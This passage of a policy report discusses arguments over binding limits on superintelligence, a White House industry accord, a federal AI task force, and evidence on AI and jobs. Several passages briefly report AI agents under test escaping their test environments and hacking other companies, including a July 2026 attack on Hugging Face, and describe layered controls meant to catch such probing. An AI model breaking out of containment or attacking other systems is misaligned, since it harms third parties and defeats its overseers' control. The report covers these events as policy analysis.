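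The arguments against binding limits partly conflict and support different policies. Losing a race to superintelligence would be a disaster only if superintelligence is near and gives its owner great power, and people who call the danger distant usually doubt this. A treaty that bound China would remove the fear of losing a race but would still delay the benefits of superintelligence.

### The race with China

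Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and now Trump's AI czar, told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high," according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* reports that he rejects a pause because other countries would carry on. Trump expects a winner, a loser and probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

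For this argument to work, rivals must keep developing superintelligence if American companies stop, the first to build it must gain an advantage that others can't overcome, and the winner must be able to control it.

Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. He may be right, but the US government has done little to find out. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the United Nations Security Council in September that governments should avoid new international bodies that could hold back innovation. Six days later Trump said he did not want to work with China's president, Xi Jinping, on governing AI. Yet iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the two have discussed the subject and agreed that safety measures are necessary. That is far from agreeing to a limit,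 but it suggests that China is willing to talk.

The effect of a delay depends on the size of the American lead. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* reports that in June Sacks put the lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts". If Chinese companies kept up their pace, a one-year pause by the United States alone would use up the whole lead. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up roughly a sixth to a quarter of it if every American company did the same. Under Amodei's plan, 90-day waits after each of three generations of models could add up to nine months. The race is therefore a good reason to avoid a long pause that binds only American companies, but a much weaker reason to avoid a single short delay.

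The most doubtful assumption is that the winner could control a superintelligence. If nobody can control one, the country that builds it first is the first to face the disaster. If control is possible but difficult, a lead is valuable because it gives the leader time to work on safety, and a government that refuses to use any of that time gets little safety from being ahead. Chinese officials can also reason as Clayton does, in which case both countries will move faster than either would choose to alone.

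### The cost of delay

Even without a rival, a limit could deprive people of cures, cheaper goods and new discoveries. In 2025 Sacks compared AI with the early internet, arguing that the United States would not have come to dominate the internet if it had passed hundreds or thousands of rules out of fear, according to FedScoop's *White House AI czar on race with China*. The comparison is a fair warning about rules for ordinary AI products, but it is less useful for superintelligence because even a badly regulated internet was never likely to escape human control.

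Whether delaying superintelligence would save lives overall depends on how much the delay would reduce the risk of human extinction. About 62 million people die each year, out of a world population of more than 8 billion. As a rough calculation, if a superintelligence would immediately halve the number of deaths, a one-year delay would result in about 31 million additional deaths. Even counting only people alive today, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

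The assumption makes the case for speed look stronger, since new treatments would still have to be tested and manufactured. But a delay saves nobody if developers learn nothing useful in the extra time, and a permanent ban would mean the same loss of life every year.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies gain control over the rules or officials meant to restrain them. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative opinion column, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, a US regulator that approved no new major airline in 40 years.

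In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic had supported a California law that requires AI developers to be open about safety and protects whistleblowers. Sacks repeated the charge after Amodei published his plan in November 2026. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his complaint that the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small models that businesses customise for themselves.

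In 2025, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had already suggested thresholds that exempt start-ups. Amodei's rules would apply to frontier models, so they should have little effect on a company that adapts a small model for its accounts department. But small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove the safeguards. A threshold also doesn't help a start-up that wants to build a frontier model itself. The aviation board chose which airlines could fly which routes, and a federal licence to train large models could similarly restrict entry, although a duty to report accidents would not.

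Sacks does not object to slowing down as such. In a post on 13 September, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that they should "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough. He argues that their two companies lead the field and so need nobody's permission. He also thinks the companies have a selfish reason to be careful, because customers avoid unpredictable models and victims of a damaging cyberattack could sue.

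Liability has an advantage over audits, since a start-up pays only if its product does harm. But a company can't pay more than it has. If a company with $50 billion in assets takes a risk that could cause $500 billion of damage, other people bear at least nine-tenths of the possible loss. And nobody could sue after human extinction. Amodei responds to the suggestion that companies should act alone by saying that only a law can ensure that all of them comply.

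The capture charge is stronger when applied to the choice of evaluators. Sacks says METR, a group that Amodei named as a possible evaluator, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Congress could reduce that problem by having a public agency choose and pay the evaluators. The agency would still need people who understand the technology. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, that governments often don't know what questions to ask about AI and need the industry's help to regulate it well. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, told Chalfant that officials should collect information from the companies but not let them write the rules.

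### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, makes the fullest case that the danger is overstated. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity or the internet, could change the economy enormously, but over decades and with people still in charge of it. Researchers may improve models quickly, but companies still have to turn those models into products, and their customers have to reorganise their work before the products are much use. Hospitals and power companies do this slowly because mistakes are serious and regulators oversee them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slow pace to give people time to find and fix problems.

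They prefer to build resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, rather than restrict AI. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot reliably distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so they would put most of the defence where the email arrives, for example in better filters. They also support incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and public money for research on AI's risks. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few approved companies, partly because everyone would then depend on those few, and a single failure could do more damage. They also expect such limits to become harder to enforce as the cost of building a given model falls.

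The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face exposed a weakness in the argument that slow adoption limits the harm AI can do. OpenAI was still testing the agents involved, so they could do harm before any hospital or bank had adopted them. Slow adoption by customers does not limit what happens inside the company that builds the AI.

Resilience also depends on people hearing about failures. OpenAI and other companies later disclosed more escapes, often weeks or months after they happened and sometimes only because outside researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. A legal duty to report incidents would help and would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's approach. In their favour, Hugging Face noticed the attack, reported it and survived, as they would expect in a resilient society. We can't infer from this attack whether people would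 recover from something much more capable.

Sacks has made the argument more bluntly. In June he compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change and said there was "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe, though he added that he was open to evidence. The attack a month later was not a catastrophe, but it provided evidence that Sacks did not have in June that agents can escape and hack other companies.

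### The White House accord

US policy mostly follows the opponents of binding limits. In March 2026, the White House proposed a federal framework to replace state AI laws and "win the AI race", according to Campus Technology's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for AI* (2026). Around the start of June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme for companies to share certain advanced models with the government before release.

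The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Its text, much of which appears in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, commits each company to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
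2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

If a model under test starts probing another company's servers, the controls should detect this and cut the connection. If they don't, the internal team should find out why, the auditor should judge whether the controls now work, and the board committee should hear from both. Each layer can catch a mistake in the one before, but the company testing the model employs the team, hires the auditor and appoints the committee.

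Six executives signed the accord with Trump: Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

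The accord contains no penalties. It also names no auditor and sets no common method of testing, as Business Standard points out. Companies do not have to publish anything, so an auditor could tell a board that the company's controls had failed without the public or the government ever finding out. Companies also do not have to stop training a model while they fix a fault.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it may also have some legal force. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that a company that broke its promises could face claims for deceptive practices, or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if it had misled investors. Customers could also write the four layers into their contracts, and courts might treat them as the standard of reasonable care. All of this would work better if the promises were more precise, because a company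 that promised "robust" controls can usually find some sense in which it kept its promise.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House's softer wording on the board committees, which "will aim" to meet by the same date.

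### Promises under competition

Critics of self-policing think competition will weaken the companies' promises. If an auditor finds a fault that would take two months to fix while a rival is about to release a similar model, the company would lose customers immediately by waiting but pay no fine for going ahead. Even executives who want to be careful may decide not to wait. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

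In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that three of those four have since disclosed that models under test got into systems they should not have reached. These incidents show that a promise can fail to cover a danger that emerges later. They don't prove that the companies broke their promises, because they happened during tests, and testing before release was what the companies had promised.

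Defenders of the accord can argue from the same history that a law would have become outdated. If Congress had turned the 2023 promises into law, companies might now be following detailed rules for testing chatbots that don't stop their agents from breaking out of the test environment. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly and update their standards, which they can do faster than Congress can amend a statute. Clayton expects governance to develop through dialogue and cites the risk-management models of the SEC, which he used to chair, and the Federal Reserve, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

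Congress gave the SEC and the Federal Reserve broad powers, so they can update detailed rules themselves and punish companies that disobey, rather than depend on voluntary promises. An AI law could work the same way, by setting a fixed duty to control dangerous models and having a regulator revise the technical standards every year. Keeping technical details out of the statute would address the danger of outdated rules, so that danger is not a good reason to go without a statute.

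Sacks's charge of capture against Amodei's plan could also be made against the accord. Six large companies will meet to write the standards for their whole industry, and every developer of frontier models is expected to adopt the same four layers. Start-ups that want to build such models did not sign the accord, but customers and insurers may still hold them to it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

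On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy and keep the United States in the lead. Clayton chairs it. His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

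The task force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI's risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement, or closer to mid-February if they run from the start of the group's work, which Stan (2026) reported on 16 October in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

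The group's most important question may be whether to require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. This duty would be binding but would not limit what anyone builds, so people who oppose a pause could support it. In November the group discussed national standards for reporting safety incidents, and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences.

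Some Democrats doubt that the task force will achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan criticised it for lacking a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or just good publicity. An adviser's report can't bind a company unless an agency already has the power to act on it or Congress passes a law.

Trump's science adviser also had to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" by 28 November. None appears to have become public by early December, but Trump's order does not require publication, so the adviser may have delivered one privately.

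## Whether AI is already costing jobs

AI has not yet measurably reduced total employment in the United States. Employers seem to be hiring fewer people in their early twenties for work that AI can do, and the shortfall has grown since 2023, but economists still disagree about how much of it AI caused. The main studies stop between June and October 2026, so they offer little evidence about the agents that finished a large share of freelance projects in November.

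### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. It follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with a sample of between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI, divides the ranking into fifths, and compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths with workers of the same age in the other three.

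Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of young workers in jobs more exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number in less exposed jobs rose by about 10%. For every 100 young workers in the more exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end. There would have been 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the less exposed ones, so the shortfall is 19%, which is the headline figure. Roughly half of that shortfall is growth that didn't happen, so the figure does not mean that a fifth of these jobs have disappeared.

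Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not dismiss more of them. The drop in hiring still counts as displacement if AI caused it.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also looked at what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do in each occupation. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users hand whole tasks to the model, and this pattern weakened steadily with age. There was no similar decline where people mostly use AI as a helper. This is their best evidence that AI is involved, since it is hard to see why higher interest rates would reduce employment only in occupations where AI does whole tasks.

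### What changed in the August revision

Many articles still quote a 16% fall, the headline figure from the November 2025 version of Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025). That figure is not directly comparable with the 19% gap. It came from a statistical model that compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, so that a struggling company that stopped all hiring would not look like evidence about AI. The 19% is a simple comparison of totals. By that measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four percentage points in 11 months.

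The within-firm result has become weaker. The researchers improved how they match job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing job codes. When they ran the first version's model on the new data, the relative fall for the most exposed fifth shrank from about 11% to about 5%, a fall that could be due to chance. The fall for the next fifth held up, at about 12%. The old model was the best answer to the objection that young people in exposed jobs just happened to work for struggling companies, so the weaker result hurts the study's case, even though its new headline number is bigger.

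### Other explanations for the gap

Fortune (2026) reports that critics have blamed interest rates, overhiring by technology companies, remote work and the pandemic. Overhiring explains little of the gap, which is much the same when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations and only slightly smaller when they leave out technology firms.

Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau study, estimates that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment through mid-2025. It also finds that hiring of young workers dropped abruptly relative to hiring of older workers in the same industries around the time of ChatGPT's release. Few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months, so some must have been responding to what they expected AI to do, or to something else that changed at about the same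 time.

Researchers still disagree about whether remote work explains the link between AI and junior hiring. Using data from online profiles and job adverts, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link mostly disappears once they account for how easily people can do a job from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same calculation on ADP's payroll data and found that the AI link remained, while the link with remote work weakened.

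Education is a more serious problem because exposed jobs tend to require a degree, so anything that hurt recent graduates would look like an effect of AI. Young people's employment growth differs by about 18 points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, but the gap falls to 9 when the researchers adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. In a second sample it falls to 6, which could be due to chance. The researchers reply that AI is best at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach, so the adjustment may remove part of the effect they are looking for. These data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

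The decline may also have begun too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. iXBT's *Рынок труда отреагировал на ИИ ещё до запуска ChatGPT* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a study that found unemployment risk in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, most of a year before ChatGPT. Graduates from the class of 2021 onwards were also less likely than earlier ones to enter those occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see something similar in exposed jobs, which boomed during the pandemic and have since lost about 30 points relative to the least exposed. They estimate that the first 13 points returned exposed jobs to their usual position in late 2022, and the other 17 came later. The end of the boom doesn't explain those 17 points, but a slower trend that started before ChatGPT might.

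Finally, ADP's clients are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was about 2 points, too small to rule out zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. The results are very similar for professional, information and financial firms, where the gap is above 20 points in both sources. They differ for education, health care and government, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing much faster than others. Young people have therefore probably lost ground in office jobs at private companies, but the 19% figure should not be applied to the whole economy.

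### Studies that find no effect

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for signs that AI had hurt graduates who entered the job market in summer 2026, a group many people expected it to harm. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared June to August 2026 with the previous four summers. They also compared the graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree.

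None of these comparisons showed a significant rise in unemployment. Official unemployment figures leave out people who want a job but aren't actively looking. Including them raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

The survey interviews few recent graduates in any month, so a modest rise could be real but not statistically significant. Also, if AI had already reduced hiring in 2024 and 2025, comparing summer 2026 with those summers would show only the additional effect.

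The Budget Lab at Yale University studies workers of all ages. Its update of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The lab also tracks the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were displacing many workers, that share should fall in occupations exposed to AI and rise in others, but so far such shifts have not clearly followed AI's arrival.

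The claim that Yale found no disruption 33 months after ChatGPT's release still circulates. It comes from Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) and other reports of the lab's first study. The 33 months ended in August 2025, but the French site Clubic presented the figure as current in 2026, in *L'IA n'a pas détruit le marché du travail*. The October update covers more than a year of additional data and reaches much the same conclusion. However, its measure can miss changes within an occupation. If one firm replaces two junior accountants with one experienced accountant and another does the reverse, the age mix changes within each firm but the share of accountants stays the same. The measure would also miss a fall in junior hiring that was offset by experienced hiring.

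Some studies find exposed workers doing better. Brookings cites research by Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag in which unemployment rose less in more exposed occupations. Pew Research Center's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (2026) compares 2023–26 with 2017–19 and finds that men's employment grew faster in more exposed occupations, while women's employment growth barely varied with exposure. But Pew's comparison starts before the pandemic, so its figures include the boom that preceded ChatGPT. Recent growth has been much slower. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly summary of ADP's payroll data, reports that employment grew by 0.1% in highly exposed occupations and 1.1% in the least exposed in the year to July 2026.

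AI might reduce pay before it reduces employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, reports a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in occupations exposed to AI after 2023, but no detectable effect on employment. The decline was largest among the lowest earners and absent among the highest, which is surprising because AI mostly does office work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between exposed and other jobs, though their records leave out bonuses and shares.

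### How both sets of results can be right

Young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. If 160 million people have jobs, roughly the US figure, and 2% of them are young workers in exposed occupations, that group numbers 3.2 million. A 16% fall in its employment would eliminate 512,000 jobs, or about 0.3% of the total. That is less than the margin of error of around 600,000 in the household survey's estimate of the monthly change in employment. Spread over three and a half years, the losses would come to about 12,000 a month, in a country where employers hire more than five million people a month.

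Total employment may fall by less than that, because people who can't get one job often take another. Among young workers in ADP's data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline in exposed ones, and their total employment fell by only about 2%. If all 512,000 people had stayed out of work and kept looking, the unemployment rate would have risen by about 0.3 percentage points. The actual rate rose from 3.4% in April 2023 to 4.1% in October 2026. That increase could already include an effect of this size, but nobody could separate it from other causes using the overall rate alone.

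Fairlie and Wu studied young graduates directly, so the small size of the group can't explain why they found nothing. The household survey they used measures something different from the payroll data. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is missing from the exposed occupations in the payroll data but counts as employed in the survey. Someone who goes to graduate school instead drops out of Fairlie and Wu's sample. Others may have joined small new firms that don't use ADP. So young people could be losing access to a particular kind of career without becoming unemployed, which would be a real loss but different from mass joblessness.

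### What employers report

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys businesses in its region each year. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), an article on the bank's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that more than 60% of service firms now use AI, up from 40% in 2025. Among manufacturers, the share rose from 26% to about half.

Realtid's *Här slår AI mot jobben* (2026), a Swedish news report, reports that 4% of service firms that use AI had laid people off because of it in the previous six months, up from 1% a year earlier. About 15% had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, and 34% were retraining staff. No manufacturers reported layoffs. This fits the payroll data, in which employment falls because firms hire less.

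The survey measures the share of firms that have cut jobs, so it doesn't show how many jobs were lost. The figure would be 4% whether each of those firms let two people go or one of them was a bank that dismissed a thousand. Most firms also still make limited use of AI. Realtid reports that only 17% of employees at the median service firm use it. Low use could explain why so few firms have cut jobs, and if it does, the 4% is weak evidence of what will happen when use becomes more intensive.

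Managers' forecasts don't help much in judging whether AI is already costing jobs. In 2025, 13% of service firms using AI expected to lay people off in the coming months (Fortune, 2025), but a year later only 4% said they had done so in the previous six months. HR Dive notes that the New York Fed had already warned that such forecasts might not come true, because a similar share of firms had predicted layoffs the year before and very few had made any.

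There is less evidence from other countries, but it looks similar. In France, employment of people aged 15 to 29 in the information technology sector fell 7.4% in the year to the end of 2025 while the sector's output kept growing, Clubic reports. In Sweden, an organisation that helps laid-off office workers examined about 50,000 cases and found no sign that AI was causing a growing share of the layoffs.

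### What layoff counts measure

News reports often cite Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers attributed 116,175 cuts to AI from January to August 2026. *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a German financial news report from aktiencheck.de, puts the figure at 142,393 by the end of November, about 21% of all announced cuts. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report from CFi.CN, gives Challenger's total as 214,218 since it began tracking AI as a reason in 2023. Goldman Sachs puts AI-attributed layoffs at 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, about 15,000 more than Challenger had counted by then.

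These are plans, which may change and may take years to carry out. CFi.CN reports that Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to use automation to cut its product-supply staff by 20% to 30% by 2030. Some of those people will probably retire or leave before the company has to dismiss them. The count also leaves out unannounced cuts and jobs that firms decide not to fill.

In 2026, employers have announced an average of about 13,000 job cuts a month that they attribute to AI. Even if all of those cuts took place immediately, they would equal less than 1% of the 1.6 million people whom US employers laid off or dismissed in September. The monthly number also varies widely. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). They blamed AI for 20,992 of those, more than 16 times as many as in October. A few large companies can cause a jump like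 that, so one month is weak evidence of a trend.

In November, consumer goods makers and insurers joined technology companies in citing AI for job cuts, according to Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer. He said they tied it to long-term plans for how work gets done (Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026)). Announced cuts of all kinds in the first 11 months were 41% lower than in the same period of 2025, but AI-related cuts rose by 160%. Either AI is displacing more people while other causes of layoffs fade, or employers have started citing AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

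Employers have an incentive to overstate AI's role in layoffs. An executive who says AI has made workers unnecessary sounds more impressive to investors than one who admits to overhiring. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2026 that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, Clubic reports. Fairlie and Wu quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who called AI a convenient scapegoat and said that until December 2025 it was not good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting. Both men profit from AI and would rather the public did not associate it with layoffs, but Andreessen's point about timing is fair for cuts made before that date.

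Employers can also understate AI's role in job cuts, since blaming AI risks angering staff, customers and politicians. When Amazon announced 16,000 job cuts in January 2026, it said it was reducing bureaucracy, though it was also investing heavily in AI (Fortune (2026)). Clubic, however, lists Amazon among companies that cited the move to AI. Some employers may not know that AI is responsible. A translation agency that loses clients to chatbots will report weak demand, and it may never have used AI itself.

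Challenger's figure is better evidence of what companies are willing to say about AI than of how many jobs AI has displaced. Its errors go in both directions, so it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on displacement.

### How long official data would take to show displacement

How soon people who favour waiting would see job losses depends on how fast the losses come and on who suffers them.

Fast, broad displacement would soon show up in the official unemployment figures. The monthly change in the unemployment rate has a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, or some 340,000 people. If AI put five million people out of work within a year and none found another job, unemployment would rise by about 417,000 a month, which would be detectable almost at once. If the same losses were spread over five years, the rise would take about four months to exceed the margin of error. In practice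 it would take longer, because many people would find other work and statisticians would have to work out whether AI or a weak economy was responsible.

Slow losses in a small group take years to spot. The gap among young workers began to open around the start of 2023, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported it more than two and a half years later, in August 2025. Even with access to monthly payrolls, researchers took that long to notice the pattern, and at the end of 2026 economists still don't agree on what caused it.

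Government sources with enough detail are slower still. Tucker's paper, which the Census Bureau last updated in May 2026, used data up to mid-2025. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey in August 2026, the latest year available was 2024. The survey's results for 2026 are not due until about September 2027.

Firms also tend to stop hiring before they lay people off, so the layoff figures that officials watch are likely to rise late. The payroll study ends in June 2026 and Fairlie and Wu's in August, so neither can show whether employers are now reacting to the more capable agents of the autumn.

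### Data that would shorten the wait

Federal statistics cover nearly everything a researcher would need, but *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) describes them as fragmented, often late and hard to link. Government surveys frequently ask firms only whether they use AI. A firm where one marketing assistant uses a chatbot therefore gives the same answer as one that has automated its call centre, and the surveys don't connect the answers to what happened to the firms' workers.

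Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would cover everyone's employment, be updated frequently, and include each person's age and occupation. Employers already report every worker's pay to state unemployment insurance offices each quarter, but in most states they don't report the worker's occupation. If they also reported job titles, statisticians could see a fall in the hiring of junior programmers within two or three quarters, across all firms instead of one company's clients. RAND's *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S.* (2026), a doctoral dissertation, also recommends making individual employment and wage records easier to use and better measuring what firms do with AI.

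The dashboard that Brynjolfsson runs with the payroll company ADP uses private data to cut the delay in employment data to weeks, but only for firms like ADP's clients. ADP keeps its clients anonymous, so researchers can't check whether the firms that stopped hiring young people are the ones that adopted AI.

Linking data on AI use to payroll records would allow that check, but it would not by itself show whether AI caused a change in employment. Growing companies may be quicker to buy new software, which would make AI appear to create jobs that those companies would have added anyway. A government that insists on knowing the cause before it acts should expect to wait years, even with much better statistics.

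## Whether displaced workers would find comparable work

After past waves of automation, total employment recovered, but many displaced workers never found work that paid as well. AI will probably follow the same pattern at first. But if machines became able to do new kinds of work as cheaply as old ones, people might find jobs only at very low wages.

### How automation can create jobs

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a list of tasks, each done by a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. In their model, automation displaces people from the tasks that machines now do for less. It also lowers costs, so customers buy more of the product or spend the savings on something else, and employers need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. New tasks may also appear, such as maintaining the machines or providing a service that nobody could afford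 before.

How much a technology helps workers depends on how much money it saves. Suppose an insurer pays clerks $100 to process a batch of claims. If software does the work for $95, the clerks lose $100 in pay, while the insurer and its customers gain only $5. If the software costs $20, the insurer and its customers gain $80 and may spend much of it on things that people make. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the $95 software a "so-so" technology because it is good enough to replace workers but saves little money. Mediocre AI could therefore be worse for workers than excellent AI, as long as people still have other tasks to do.

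New tasks for workers have not always made up for those lost to automation. In a 2019 study of the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that new tasks roughly offset displacement in the four decades after the Second World War, but offset only about half of it in the three decades after 1987. The country still added tens of millions of jobs in those later decades, so a shortage of new tasks may slow wage growth rather than cause unemployment.

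### When lower prices save jobs

Cheaper products create more work only if people buy a lot more of them. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand. A 1% price cut raises sales by about 2% if the elasticity is 2, and by about 0.5% if it is 0.5.

Suppose productivity in an industry doubles, so each product takes half as much labour, and competition halves the price. If the price elasticity of demand is *e*, sales grow by a factor of 2^*e*, so employment changes by a factor of 2^(*e*−1).

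| Elasticity of demand | Sales, compared with before | Employment, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141% | 71% |
| 1 | 200% | 100% |
| 2 | 400% | 200% |

The elasticity can change as an industry matures. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, uses the same reasoning to explain why US textile, steel and car makers added workers for decades and later shed them. Cotton mills became nearly thirty times as productive during the nineteenth century, but Americans bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the mills needed more than three times as many workers. Eventually most people had all the cloth they wanted, and lower prices no longer increased sales much. Production jobs in woven-cloth mills fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of imports.

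AI could have opposite effects on employment in two equally exposed occupations, such as software development and tax preparation. Many small businesses can't afford custom software, so a lower price might bring developers many new customers. Households file one tax return a year whatever the price, so tax preparers could lose work as AI does more of it.

Bessen assumes that technology makes workers more productive without replacing them completely. If software drafts contracts with no lawyer involved, selling twice as many contracts creates no work for lawyers. He also assumes that competition makes companies pass the savings on to customers. A company with no serious rivals could keep its prices high, so demand would not grow.

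### Why wages could fall even if jobs remain

In his talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Anton Korinek argues that no economic law requires technology to create jobs. New tasks went to people in the past because machines couldn't do them. If an AI system could do a new task as soon as someone thought of it, an employer would choose the system or a person depending on which was cheaper.

People might still find work in such an economy. AI needs chips and electricity, which are limited, so its owners would use them for the most profitable tasks and leave some others to people. Economists call this comparative advantage. For example, a surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because she earns more by spending that time operating.

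Comparative advantage does not guarantee a decent wage, though. If software can do an hour of a clerk's work for $12, an employer has no reason to pay the clerk more than that. If the cost drops to $2, the clerk can earn at most $2 an hour from that work. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht expects AI agents to keep getting cheaper, while wages can fall only so far before people can't live on them.

The cap applies only to tasks that machines can do, so average wages depend on how much other work remains. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes a race between automation and investment in capital such as machines and buildings. If automation is slow enough, investment keeps raising the demand for people in the remaining tasks, and wages may rise forever. If automation is fast, displaced workers crowd into those tasks before investment has created enough demand for them,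 and wages fall. If there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, and machines reach it, wages collapse. Korinek and Suh add that a shortage of something nobody can make more of, such as land, could deepen the fall.

### Work that might stay human

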